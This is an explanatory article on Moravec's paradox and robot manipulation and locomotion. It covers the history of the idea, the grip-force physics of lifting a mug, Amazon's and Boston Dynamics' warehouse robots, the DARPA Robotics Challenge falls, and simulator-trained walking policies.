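# Moravec's paradox and physical common sense in robots

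## What Moravec's paradox says and where it came from

Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract tasks people find hard, such as chess and algebra, are often easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people manage without thinking, are hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote about it in the 1980s. Other researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks at MIT, made much the same point in that decade.

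Chess is the usual illustration. Programs could choose good moves long before robots could reliably pick up a piece and put it down. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that his university had built two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. Finding and moving ordinary chess pieces still required "a complex and unreliable machine." In Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024), Mack DeGeurin wrote that software could easily beat the strongest player, but that getting a robot to pick one chess piece out of a cluttered pile would take a feat of engineering.

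Moravec's best-known statement of the idea is in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Brooks focused more on how researchers had misjudged the difficulty so badly. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that early AI had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, symbolic integration, theorems and hard word problems in algebra. Telling a coffee cup from a chair, or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room, did not count as intelligence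 because any four-year-old could do it.

### Why researchers expected the rest to follow

The choice to begin with abstract problems goes back at least to Alan Turing. In a 1948 paper, which Brooks discusses in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing imagined a robot with television cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands, and thought that building one was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine. But he thought this approach too slow and impractical, so he proposed to see what a brain could do more or less without a body, starting with games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games, translation and mathematics took up much of AI's first decade.

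By 1965 computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. That year Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Because programs could already do things that clever people found difficult, seeing and walking looked like minor problems left to solve. According to the blog post *Tentative Thoughts* (2024), people in 1966 assumed that reasoning about the objects in a picture was harder than finding them. Software became somewhat reliable at finding them only around 2011.

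In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec summed up the results as "What a shock!" The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The conditions were also easy. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks describes Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International in Menlo Park. Its builders kept it in a room of large blocks, painted each side of each block a different matte colour, and carefully controlled the lighting.

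### The Stanford Cart

Moravec encountered the problem first-hand as a doctoral student at Stanford, where he worked on the Cart, a wheeled platform about a metre square that carried a television camera and was linked by radio to a computer. In 1979 it crossed a cluttered room without a human driver, which took five hours according to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, a page on his website.

*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) explains why the Cart took ten to fifteen minutes over each move of a little under a metre. At each stop the Cart slid its camera along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out some thirty distinctive patches in the middle picture, mostly corners with strong contrast, and searched for the same patches in the other eight. Nearby points shift more than distant ones as a camera moves sideways, so the program could calculate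 a patch's distance from the size of its shift. It did this for all 36 possible pairs of pictures, because correct matches gave distances that agreed, while false matches gave scattered ones. It then drew the obstacles as circles on a floor plan, found a short path between them and drove the Cart forward. The program also had to work out from the next nine pictures how far the Cart had really travelled, because the motors were accurate only to about 20 per cent at best.

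Moravec recorded three full runs of about 20 metres. In the first indoor run, the Cart steered around a chair, a large cardboard icosahedron (a solid with twenty faces) and a cardboard tree, then met a cluttered wall and backed up several times looking for a way past. In the other indoor run, it was lining up with a narrow gap when the battery ran low and Moravec had to end the attempt. In the outdoor run, the program lost track of the Cart's position, and the Cart drove into the icosahedron, which Moravec moved out of the way by hand. Sunlight also caused trouble because the program was so slow that shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and it tended to track their sharp edges.

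The program never missed a chair, but it missed the clean white cardboard shapes about half the time, because a smooth white surface has no corners to match from one picture to the next. Moravec had built the shapes to look like diagrams from a 3D drawing program, and called them "a terrible mistake". For a person, the icosahedron is, if anything, easier to make out than a chair. The Cart's ability to detect an object depended on the contrast in the image, which human intuitions about easy and hard objects did not predict.

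### Brooks's response

Brooks had joined the same Stanford laboratory in 1977 to work on computer vision. By 1985 he was at MIT and frustrated. His programs built a model of the world, planned inside it and then acted, and he was overwhelmed by the mathematics needed to estimate how far the model had drifted from the real room. Insects got around well with very few neurons, and he doubted that they did it by building three-dimensional models, so he stopped using one. Brooks (1990) argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and complete, and a robot need only sense it often enough. His robots ran many simple behaviours side by side, each linking a sensor reading directly to a movement. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The part of Herbert that found cans sent the arm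 no information about them. It lined the robot up with the can, and the arm started to move once the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. The six-legged Genghis walked over rough ground with no central record of where its body was.

The approach had large practical success. Brooks credits it with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. These are vacuum cleaners, which have to move around a house but do not have to grasp objects. But Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the humanoid robots now attracting hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, will not become dexterous.

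### Two claims with one name

People use "Moravec's paradox" for two different claims, and one could be true without the other.

Moravec himself claimed that perceiving and moving take far more computation than reasoning does. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to work on sight and movement but perhaps a hundred thousand on abstract thought. Some layers of nerve cells in the retina detect edges and motion. He compared them with computer vision programs that do a similar job and estimated that matching a human retina would take about a billion computations per second, the full power of a Cray 2, one of the leading supercomputers of the time. Scaling up to the whole brain, he got ten trillion per second, or ten thousand Crays. His example of the opposite extreme was arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand, published 707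 digits in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer on test produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec concluded that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

These figures are very rough. The estimate for the brain assumes that the rest of it does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. The Cart isn't clear evidence for the claim either, because the work closest to reasoning took about as long as low-level vision. Of the fifteen minutes the Cart needed per metre, about five went on capturing pictures, five on low-level vision, and five on updating the map, planning the path and drawing diagrams for Moravec to look at.

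One way to check the claim is to see whether robots got better as computers got faster. Moravec thought they had. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he wrote that until about 1990 robotics researchers had only about a million instructions per second to work with. By the middle of the decade, expensive workstations were a hundred times faster, and robots began to do things they had not been able to do before, such as driving long distances at speed. The timing fits, but methods also improved in those years. By 1991, Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard at Oxford had a much better statistical method for a robot to build a map while working out its own position on it, and that work later went into self-driving cars.

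The popular reading takes Pinker's slogan literally, as a prediction that tasks easy for people will be hard for machines and vice versa. That prediction is disputed. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the standard pair of examples: computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Yet he describes the correlation between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for AI as weak at best. If that is right, how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. Pinker's own examples of easy problems that are hard for machines were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question, and software now handles faces and questions routinely. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and argues, in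 AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), that nobody has ever tested the aphorism and that it mostly reflects which problems researchers choose to work on.

### Physical common sense

Physical common sense is the everyday grasp of how objects behave and how they respond to handling. It includes both predicting what objects will do and using that knowledge while acting. A person carrying a full cup across a room knows that it will spill if it tips, and also slows down and levels the cup when the liquid starts to slosh. Predicting correctly doesn't guarantee handling an object well. Many people who know that an egg will break under too much pressure would still crush one with an unfamiliar pair of tongs.

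Early AI researchers mostly treated common sense as a stock of facts. Moravec complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Cyc, a ten-year project at a computing consortium in Austin, Texas, set out to write down the missing facts, and its team expected to need over a hundred million logic sentences about everyday objects and actions. But some of what a robot needs to know is hard to put into sentences. Moravec's examples included how much force it takes to turn a tap and how hard to throw a stone.

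Prediction also has limits that more knowledge will not remove. Popular Science retells an example from a talk by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. A robot pushes a bottle across a table with the same force and in the same way every time, but the bottle always stops somewhere slightly different, partly because of microscopic bumps in the table's surface. Even with complete knowledge of bottles, the robot would still have to look where this one had stopped and adjust.

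### How a robot works, and how people train one

A robot runs in a loop. Sensors measure the world and the robot's own body. These are usually cameras and encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and sometimes force sensors in the wrists or feet. A program called the policy turns the readings into the next movement. The motors carry it out, and the loop starts again with new readings. Most of Brooks's robots in 1990 updated 25 times a second, while the Cart needed at least ten minutes for each loop. Most robot arms end in a gripper, often just two fingers that close on an object. Roboticists use "manipulation" for moving and changing objects, and "locomotion" for moving the robot's own body by walking, running or climbing.

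Brooks and his students wrote their policies by hand. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a program whose output for a given input depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. There are two main ways to train a robot's policy.

One method is imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded examples of a task. Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and joint movements at each moment. Training then adjusts the network towards the movement the person made in each situation. This can work well close to the recorded examples, but a small error can put the robot in a position that no recording covers, where its next movement is likely to be worse. The recordings are also expensive because each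 one takes a person, a robot and some time, and there is no equivalent of the internet from which to collect millions more.

Teleoperation can also mislead an audience. At a Tesla event in 2024, humanoid robots seemed to mix drinks and chat with guests on their own, but reporters later established that Tesla workers nearby were controlling them. Such a demonstration can show that the arms and hands are capable of the task, but not whether any policy could take over from the person.

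Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The policy tries movements, each result gets a score, and training makes the movements that scored well more likely. Moravec sketched the idea in 1991 with a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff. Its program can choose to chop with the right hand or the left, and each choice has a weight. When the robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet, the weight of the choice it just made goes down, and after enough bangs it chops with the other hand. Learning this way in a real kitchen would be slow and would damage the cabinets, so Moravec expected later robots to rehearse in a simulated kitchen first, where each collision would change the weights as a real one would. Roboticists now do train robots in simulators. The rehearsal is only useful if the simulated kitchen behaves enough like the real one, so someone has to build in details such as how stiff the tap is and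 how far a pushed bottle slides.

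## Picking up a cup

Suppose a robot arm with a camera and a two-fingered gripper has to move an empty 0.35 kg ceramic mug from a kitchen table, where it stands among other objects, to the next table. The robot has to find the mug, choose where to hold it, reach that spot without knocking anything over, close its fingers, lift, correct for any slipping, carry the mug across and put it down. A person does this in a few seconds, usually while thinking about something else. Most of the difficulty for the robot begins when its fingers touch the mug, although it must also compensate for errors from the earlier steps.

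### Finding the mug and reaching for it

A person who glances at a mug on a table perceives the whole mug, including the side that faces away. A robot starts with a grid of coloured pixels. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to the mug, and the robot then estimates the distance to each one, often by comparing pictures from two cameras, much as the Stanford Cart did with one sliding camera. These distances are never exact. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that Amazon built to put goods on crowded warehouse shelves, where semi-transparent elastic bands hold the goods in. Looking through the bands with two cameras, the robot misjudges depth by 1.16 cm on average, and a one-camera method was off by 2.14 cm. Depth is easier to measure for a mug in plain view, but an error of a centimetre is still enough to bring a finger down on the rim instead of beside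 it. The robot also has to guess the shape of the far side and whether there is a handle there.

The robot must next choose where to grip the mug. People put finger and thumb on opposite sides without deciding to, because friction can then keep their fingers from slipping. The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest sideways force a contact can resist divided by the force pressing the two surfaces together. A finger slides if it pushes at more than arctan μ from the perpendicular to the surface. This limit is about 27 degrees for μ = 0.5, a plausible value for a dry mug, and about 14 degrees for μ = 0.25, which is plausible for a wet one. So the robot needs two points where the straight line between them is within that angle of the perpendicular at both ends. Its software typically generates many candidate pairs from the mug's estimated shape, discards those that fail this test or that the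 fingers cannot reach, and ranks the rest. It should also prefer points level with or above the mug's centre of mass, since a mug held too low can tip over in the grip.

A person reaching for the mug opens the hand slightly wider than necessary and steers around the milk jug. The robot needs a path for the whole arm, including the elbow, that touches nothing. Engineers understand this part fairly well, and the main difficulty is computing time. Hudson and colleagues reduced that time by using the fact that their robot always starts at the same conveyor and ends at a shelf. They computed about 300,000 paths in advance, and the robot looks up a close match and adjusts it within milliseconds. This method is less useful in a kitchen, where the mug could be anywhere.

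### How hard to squeeze

When the fingers close, each presses on the mug with a force N. Friction at one finger can hold up at most μN, so two fingers can hold up 2μN. Pulling the other way is the weight of the mug, mg, where m is its mass and g is gravity (9.81 m/s²). If the hand is also accelerating upwards at a rate a, the fingers have to supply a further ma. The mug stays put as long as 2μN is at least m(g + a), which gives

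$$N \ge \frac{m(g+a)}{2\mu}$$

Physiologists use the same condition for human hands. *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* gives the minimum grip force, summed over both digits, as the load divided by the coefficient of friction.

When the 0.35 kg mug is held still, a is zero and the minimum grip force is about 3.4 newtons per finger at μ = 0.5. A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. If the mug is wet and μ drops to 0.25, the minimum doubles to about 6.9 N. Lifting the dry mug briskly, at 2 m/s², raises the minimum to 4.1 N. Braking while lowering the mug also raises it, because the acceleration is again upward.

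The obvious answer is to squeeze everything hard enough for the worst case. A paper cup is the standard reason why that fails. Here are the minimum forces per finger for both kinds of cup, held still, taking 10 g as the weight of the paper one:

| Cup | Mass | Dry (μ = 0.5) | Wet (μ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, empty | 0.35 kg | 3.4 N | 6.9 N |
| Mug with 250 ml of coffee | 0.60 kg | 5.9 N | 11.8 N |
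| Paper cup, empty | 0.01 kg | 0.1 N | 0.2 N |
| Paper cup with 250 ml of coffee | 0.26 kg | 2.6 N | 5.1 N |

A grip of 6.9 N, just enough to hold the wet mug, is about seventy times what the dry empty paper cup needs, and two fingertips pressing that hard may well buckle the thin paper wall. The full paper cup is harder to grip safely because the force it needs is much closer to the force that crushes it. People wrap more of the hand around the cup or hold it near the stiff rim, but a gripper with two small pads can only partly copy this.

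Amazon's stowing robot clamps every item with the same 80 N, which by the formula would hold 8 kg at μ = 0.5. That force crushes light cardboard boxes, and Hudson and colleagues attribute about a tenth of the items the robot damages to this crushing.

Setting the force precisely is also hard because a small position error, harmless before the fingers touch the mug, produces a force error after contact. That force error can be large when stiff fingers press on stiff ceramic. If finger and mug together give way by a millimetre for every 10 N, a finger that closes one millimetre too far presses with 10 N more than intended. Penn Engineering's *Physical Learning for Robotics*, an outline of a project led by the roboticist Michael Posa, calls modelling and predicting contact the "critical roadblock" in manipulation. Soft finger pads help because they turn a position error into a smaller force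 error. Measuring the force and closing until it reaches the target, as Amazon's robot does, also helps.

### Why a picture is not enough

The formula depends on the mass m and the friction coefficient μ, and a camera measures neither. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is empty or full, but the table above shows that a full one needs 2.5 N more force per finger when dry. Friction depends on the glaze, the finger pad and anything between them. A film of washing-up liquid is nearly invisible and can differ from one side of the mug to the other.

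A robot can still guess. A model trained on enough pictures and text can estimate roughly what a ceramic mug weighs, and Hudson and colleagues suggest that language models could help set the grip force for each product. This is a sensible start, and people do much the same. The Cambridge roboticist Fumiya Iida told Popular Science that people "instinctively know how much force to use", but that instinct is partly a guess too. Someone who lifts a milk carton they wrongly think is full can send it flying upwards. People can recover from bad guesses because their fingers correct them quickly.

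### What the fingertips do

In 1979 the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated that the palm side of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, most densely packed in the fingertips. Some keep responding to steady pressure or skin stretching, while others respond only to changes, such as first contact or vibration.

In the 1980s Johansson and Göran Westling, at Umeå University, measured the forces people used to lift a small object between finger and thumb. They changed the grip surfaces between sandpaper, suede and silk. People squeezed the slippery silk harder without being asked to. They began with a force that suited the previous lift, then corrected it about a tenth of a second after touching the new surface. If the object slipped, often by too little for the person to notice, the grip began to tighten about 60 to 80 milliseconds later.

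People also grip with close to the minimum force needed to hold an object. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* reports that they use 10 to 20 per cent more than the minimum, depending on how unpredictable the forces are. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* reports a margin of 20 to 50 per cent of the force used, which is 25 to 100 per cent above the minimum. For the dry empty mug, these ranges come to about 3.8 to 4.1 N and 4.3 to 6.9 N per finger. A wet mug needs 6.9 N, so most people who grip it as if it were dry will start to lose it. At 4 N per finger, the wet mug would slide about a centimetre in the 70 milliseconds before the hand reacts.

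In practice the hand often gets an earlier warning, because a fingertip loses its hold gradually. The outer part of the contact patch starts to slide while the middle still sticks. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* divides slipping into three phases and describes how skin stretch, the sliding share of the patch and vibration change across them. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* concludes that these early signs probably trigger the grip corrections. The best evidence that touch matters here is that people control their grip drastically worse when a local anaesthetic numbs their fingers, even though their muscles still work.

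Amazon's stowing robot updates its motor commands 500 times a second, so it makes 30 to 40 updates in the time a hand takes to react to a slip. Cameras are slower. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a sister robot that takes items off the same shelves. The camera on its arm delivers ten pictures a second while the arm handles an item, so the gap between pictures is longer than the human reflex. The language models that now steer some robots take even longer.

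The motors and their control loop are fast enough for the reflex, but getting a useful signal is harder. A force sensor in the wrist or jaw measures the total load, which barely changes when one edge of a contact patch starts to creep. Hudson and colleagues report that their robot has trouble telling whether it has let go of items up to 2 mm thick, because its jaws flex by a similar amount. In another case, the robot pushed out a soft toy in a plastic bag, which caught on the edge of the shelf, bent downwards and fell. The toy was so soft that the force readings showed little sign of trouble. Roboticists disagree about whether a robot needs touch sensors in its fingertips.

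### Carrying it and putting it down

The liquid in a full mug shifts as the mug moves. When the hand accelerates sideways, the surface of the coffee tilts, with a slope equal to the acceleration divided by g. In a mug 8 cm across, filled to 1 cm below the rim, a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² brings the coffee to the rim. Smaller accelerations can do the same if they repeat at close to the frequency at which the coffee sloshes, which is three to four times a second in a mug of that size. This is not far above the pace of a person's steps, so a regular walk can build up a wave. People correct for this as they walk. A robot can plan a smooth path and tilt the mug into the turn, but the right path depends on how full the mug is.

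To put the mug down, a person lowers it until it rests on the table, feels the load on the fingers disappear and lets go. If a robot relies only on its estimate of the table's height, an error will make it either drop the mug the last few millimetres or press it into the table. Robots usually avoid this by moving down slowly until a force sensor registers contact. Hudson and colleagues build their robot's movements from pieces like this one, including a "move-to-touch" that ends when the force reaches a set threshold.

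### Boxes are easier than mugs

Warehouses need millions of grasps a day, and for several years Amazon invited university teams to compete at the task. In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16 per cent of the time, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). A person doing a harder version of the job picks about 400 an hour with very few errors. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the next winner picked about 100 an hour. In the 2017 contest, the winning robot succeeded in 72 per cent of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt.

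The first robots to reach commercial scale handled sealed cardboard boxes, which are easier to hold than drinking cups. A box has flat sides and keeps its shape, and the robot does not need to know what is inside. The robot can also lift it by suction, without finding two opposite sides or squeezing. A suction cup 5 cm across at half an atmosphere of vacuum pulls with almost 100 N, enough to lift a 10 kg box from above.

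Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, is a wheeled base with one arm and a suction gripper that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reported that customers' robots were unloading about 800,000 boxes a week. The second-generation Stretch, introduced in November 2026, unloads up to 1,000 boxes an hour, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026). The rate depends a lot on how much the boxes weigh and how regularly they are stacked. The same article reports more than 100,000 operating hours across all Stretch robots. Dividing 50 million boxes by those hours gives roughly 500 an hour, half the advertised peak, though both totals are round minimums. The new model has lights for dark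 trailers, and its vision system recognises most boxes without on-site programming.

Amazon's Robin arms do a similar job with packages that are ready to ship, lifting them one at a time out of a pile and placing them on small mobile robots. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the arms handled up to 6 million packages a day and more than 2 billion in total. Choosing the right package matters because a big one may have a small one on top, and one that sticks up may be mostly buried. Amazon's engineers first wrote rules for this, then trained a model on records of past picks to predict which would succeed. In a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.73 per cent of the time against 92.28 per cent for the best rule, which amounts to almost a fifth fewer failures.

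### Vulcan and the crowded shelf

Handling loose goods is much more like picking up a cup from a kitchen table. Amazon keeps them in fabric shelving units about 2.5 m tall, which mobile robots carry around the building. Each compartment holds a jumble of unrelated products behind elastic bands, and a single warehouse may stock more than a million different products. Workers stow items in these compartments more than 14 billion times a year. Amazon's robot for these shelves, Vulcan, has one version that stows items and another that picks them.

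A worker stowing by hand holds the bands aside with one hand, shoves the contents along and slides the new item in with the other. Amazon did not try to build a hand that could do this, and gave each part of the job to a separate machine:

- A person takes the items out of their crates, rejects anything damaged or unsuitable, including liquids, and lays the rest flat on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots.
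- A spinning foam disc turns each item to the right angle, so the robot never has to adjust its hold.
- The robot's gripper is a pair of paddles with conveyor belts on the inside. The item rides in between them and rides out again at the shelf, and no fingers have to go into the compartment.
- A separate arm hooks the elastic bands out of the way.
- A thin metal plank on the gripper pushes the existing contents aside, with a force sensor that measures how hard it is pushing.

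The lighting and camera positions are fixed. The robot holds up to 32 items in a rack and faces up to 52 compartments, so unlike a person asked to fetch a particular mug, it can look for an item and a compartment that fit well together and leave the awkward ones for later.

Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts by robots to stow items in compartments at a working warehouse. The robots stowed 85.9 per cent of the items properly. In 9.3 per cent of attempts they gave up and kept hold of the item, which takes time but does no harm. Most of the remaining 4.8 per cent were items that fell to the floor, and the robots damaged something in 0.24 per cent of all attempts. They succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the compartment already had room, but only 67 per cent when they had to push things aside first. From pictures alone, the robots underestimated the space they could make by 36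 mm on average, because pictures do not show how far a packet will squash. Once they had pushed against the contents of a compartment, that bias almost disappeared, although individual estimates still varied by about 34 mm. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

Vulcan Pick has a harder job because the customer has already chosen the item. It uses a suction cup and a camera, and a conveyor rises to just below the compartment to catch what comes out. Before sending a shelf to the robot, software checks existing photographs of each compartment and rejects items that it cannot identify, that lie behind others, that have no room to move, or that lack a good surface for suction. This filter cut the share of requests for which the robot could find no workable plan from more than 60 per cent to below 20 per cent.

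Park and colleagues report on 6,561 requests from January to March 2025. The robot attempted 5,157 and got 4,690 right, or 90.9 per cent. But it passed 19.4 per cent of all requests to people without trying to extract the item, because it could not open the bands safely or find a good way to pick. BTW Media calculates a success rate of about 71.5 per cent across all the requests the robot received. Both figures are fair, but the lower one is more useful to a warehouse manager, though it still leaves out the requests that the filter had already sent to people. Using the camera's ten pictures a second to correct course during the pick raised the success rate on attempts from 86 to 91 per cent. About a quarter of the failures happened because the robot also pulled out a neighbouring item.

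When Vulcan hands a task over to a person, a mobile robot has to carry the whole shelf to another station, which adds traffic to a crowded floor. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 per cent of the types of item the company stocks. The division of labour also suits the workers, because Amazon uses Vulcan for the rows near the floor and the ones about 2.4 m up, which workers otherwise reach with a step ladder, and leaves the comfortable middle rows to people.

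Amazon has installed robotic arms more slowly than robots that carry shelves. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice-president of its robotics business, told Ars Technica that the company had more than a million robots, most of which move things around, but only thousands of arms that pick up goods or packages. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, which relayed the interview in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), adds that Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Amazon announced Blue Jay, which coordinated several arms at one station, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

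## Walking, backflips and door handles

A robot has to reach an object before it can handle it, which often means going through a door. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this kind of ability publicly in June 2015, at the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. DARPA had started the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, hoping for robots that could work where people could not safely go. Each of the 23 teams had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks. DARPA deliberately limited the connection between the robots and their remote operators, so that robots able to do more by themselves would lose less time.

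DRC-HUBO, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IEEE Spectrum described its run task by task:

| Task | DRC-HUBO's time |
|---|---|
| Drive a small vehicle around barriers | just over 1 minute |
| Get out of the vehicle | under 4 minutes |
| Open a door and go through it | under 2 minutes |
| Turn a valve | about 3 minutes |
| Pick up a drill and cut a hole in a wall | about 11 minutes |
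| Move a plug from one socket to another | 13½ minutes |
| Get through rubble | under 5 minutes |
| Climb stairs | under 7 minutes |

A person could do all eight tasks in under five minutes, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation from the laboratory that came second. The drill and the plug, which needed the most precise handling, took more than half of DRC-HUBO's time. The robot got around quickly largely because it avoided walking, spending much of the course kneeling on motorised wheels attached to its knees. It held the door open with one arm while its other hand let go of the knob, then rolled through. Its designer, Jun Ho Oh, added the wheels because he thought two-legged walking was still too unstable and a single mistake would be catastrophic.

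### Why so many robots fell

Many of the robots that had to stay upright lost their balance at the door or the drill. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, compares the teams' accounts with the videos. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up. CHIMP, a four-limbed robot on tracks, got up after falling and finished third in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. The second-placed robot, an Atlas built by Boston Dynamics, completed all eight tasks on its second day. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, it then staggered through a victory lap on a hip damaged in the previous day's falls and shut down.

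Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. Operator errors mattered more, and all of the top six teams made serious ones. But the operators mostly chose targets, such as a handle to grasp, while the robot kept its own balance with control programs that engineers had written by hand. These programs typically planned the footsteps, then calculated many times a second how hard each motor should push. The calculation depended on which parts of the robot were touching something. In the controller Atkeson's team used, the commands could change abruptly whenever a foot or hand made or lost contact, which could make the robot shake.

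Engineers therefore tended to avoid contact, even where it would have helped. No robot in the finals used the stair railings or steadied itself on a door frame. But a robot can't open a door without touching it, and a narrow doorway makes accidental contact likely. In a rehearsal, Atkeson's team's Atlas caught the protective cage around its head on the door frame. The controller estimated an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground, which may have prevented a fall. According to figures Calvert cites, the team's robot took 7 minutes and 40 seconds for a push door and 9 minutes and 23 seconds for a pull door.

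The robots got into trouble when conditions differed, even slightly, from what their teams had planned for. One team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it stepped off the blocks. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how another robot got tangled in debris, which its operators had never practised for, and its motors overheated while they tried to free it. Even KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

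These problems lasted for years. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes 33 timed runs with NASA's humanoid, ten of which ended in falls. Four of the falls happened when the robot stubbed its toe on cinder blocks, because its foot followed a predefined path while its estimate of its own position drifted. At the final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a later contest for remotely operated robots, the only humanoids that stayed upright had wheels instead of legs, according to *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023).

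### How learned walking works

Engineers had long controlled walking with a simplified model, which treats the robot as a single weight on top of a weightless leg. If the weight stays at a height h, its horizontal position x obeys

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}(x - p)$$

where p is the point where the foot presses on the ground and g is gravity. The further the weight moves from above the foot, the faster it accelerates away. The model also gives the spot where the robot should put its next foot in order to come to rest:

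$$x_c = x + v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where v is the speed of the weight. For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. A shove that adds 0.3 m/s therefore means stepping about 9 cm further in the direction of the shove. The model is useful, but it leaves out the swinging arms, the weight of the legs and anything the hands are holding.

Scott Kuindersma, who spent many years at Boston Dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that this kind of model has "just gone by the wayside". Engineers now train a neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Many times a second, the network receives the robot's joint angles, the tilt of its body and a command such as a walking speed, and outputs a target position for each joint. The network gets a higher score when the robot moves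 at the commanded speed, and a lower one when it wastes energy, jerks or falls. At first the simulated robot collapses almost immediately, but it gradually learns to stand, then step, then walk.

This takes a lot of practice, so the simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 copies complete more than five months of practice in an hour. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot this way on a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground.

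The hard part is sim-to-real transfer, getting a policy trained in a simulator to work on the physical robot. A policy trained in only one simulated world can come to depend on details that are wrong in the simulator. Atkeson and colleagues listed many sources of such errors in their own models, including friction that changes with dirt and oil, parts that bend, and delays that vary. They doubted that more simulated testing would have helped them much in 2015.

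The usual solution is randomisation. Engineers give each simulated copy of the robot a different friction, mass, motor strength and delay, and often shove it at random moments. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, as long as the real values fall within that range. If the range is very wide, though, a policy trained to handle ice as well as carpet may walk too cautiously on carpet.

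Better motors also helped. Sangbae Kim, an engineer at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on legged robots before, but that robots with conventional motors broke whenever something went wrong. He developed electric motors that give way a little on impact, and they have become much cheaper over the past decade.

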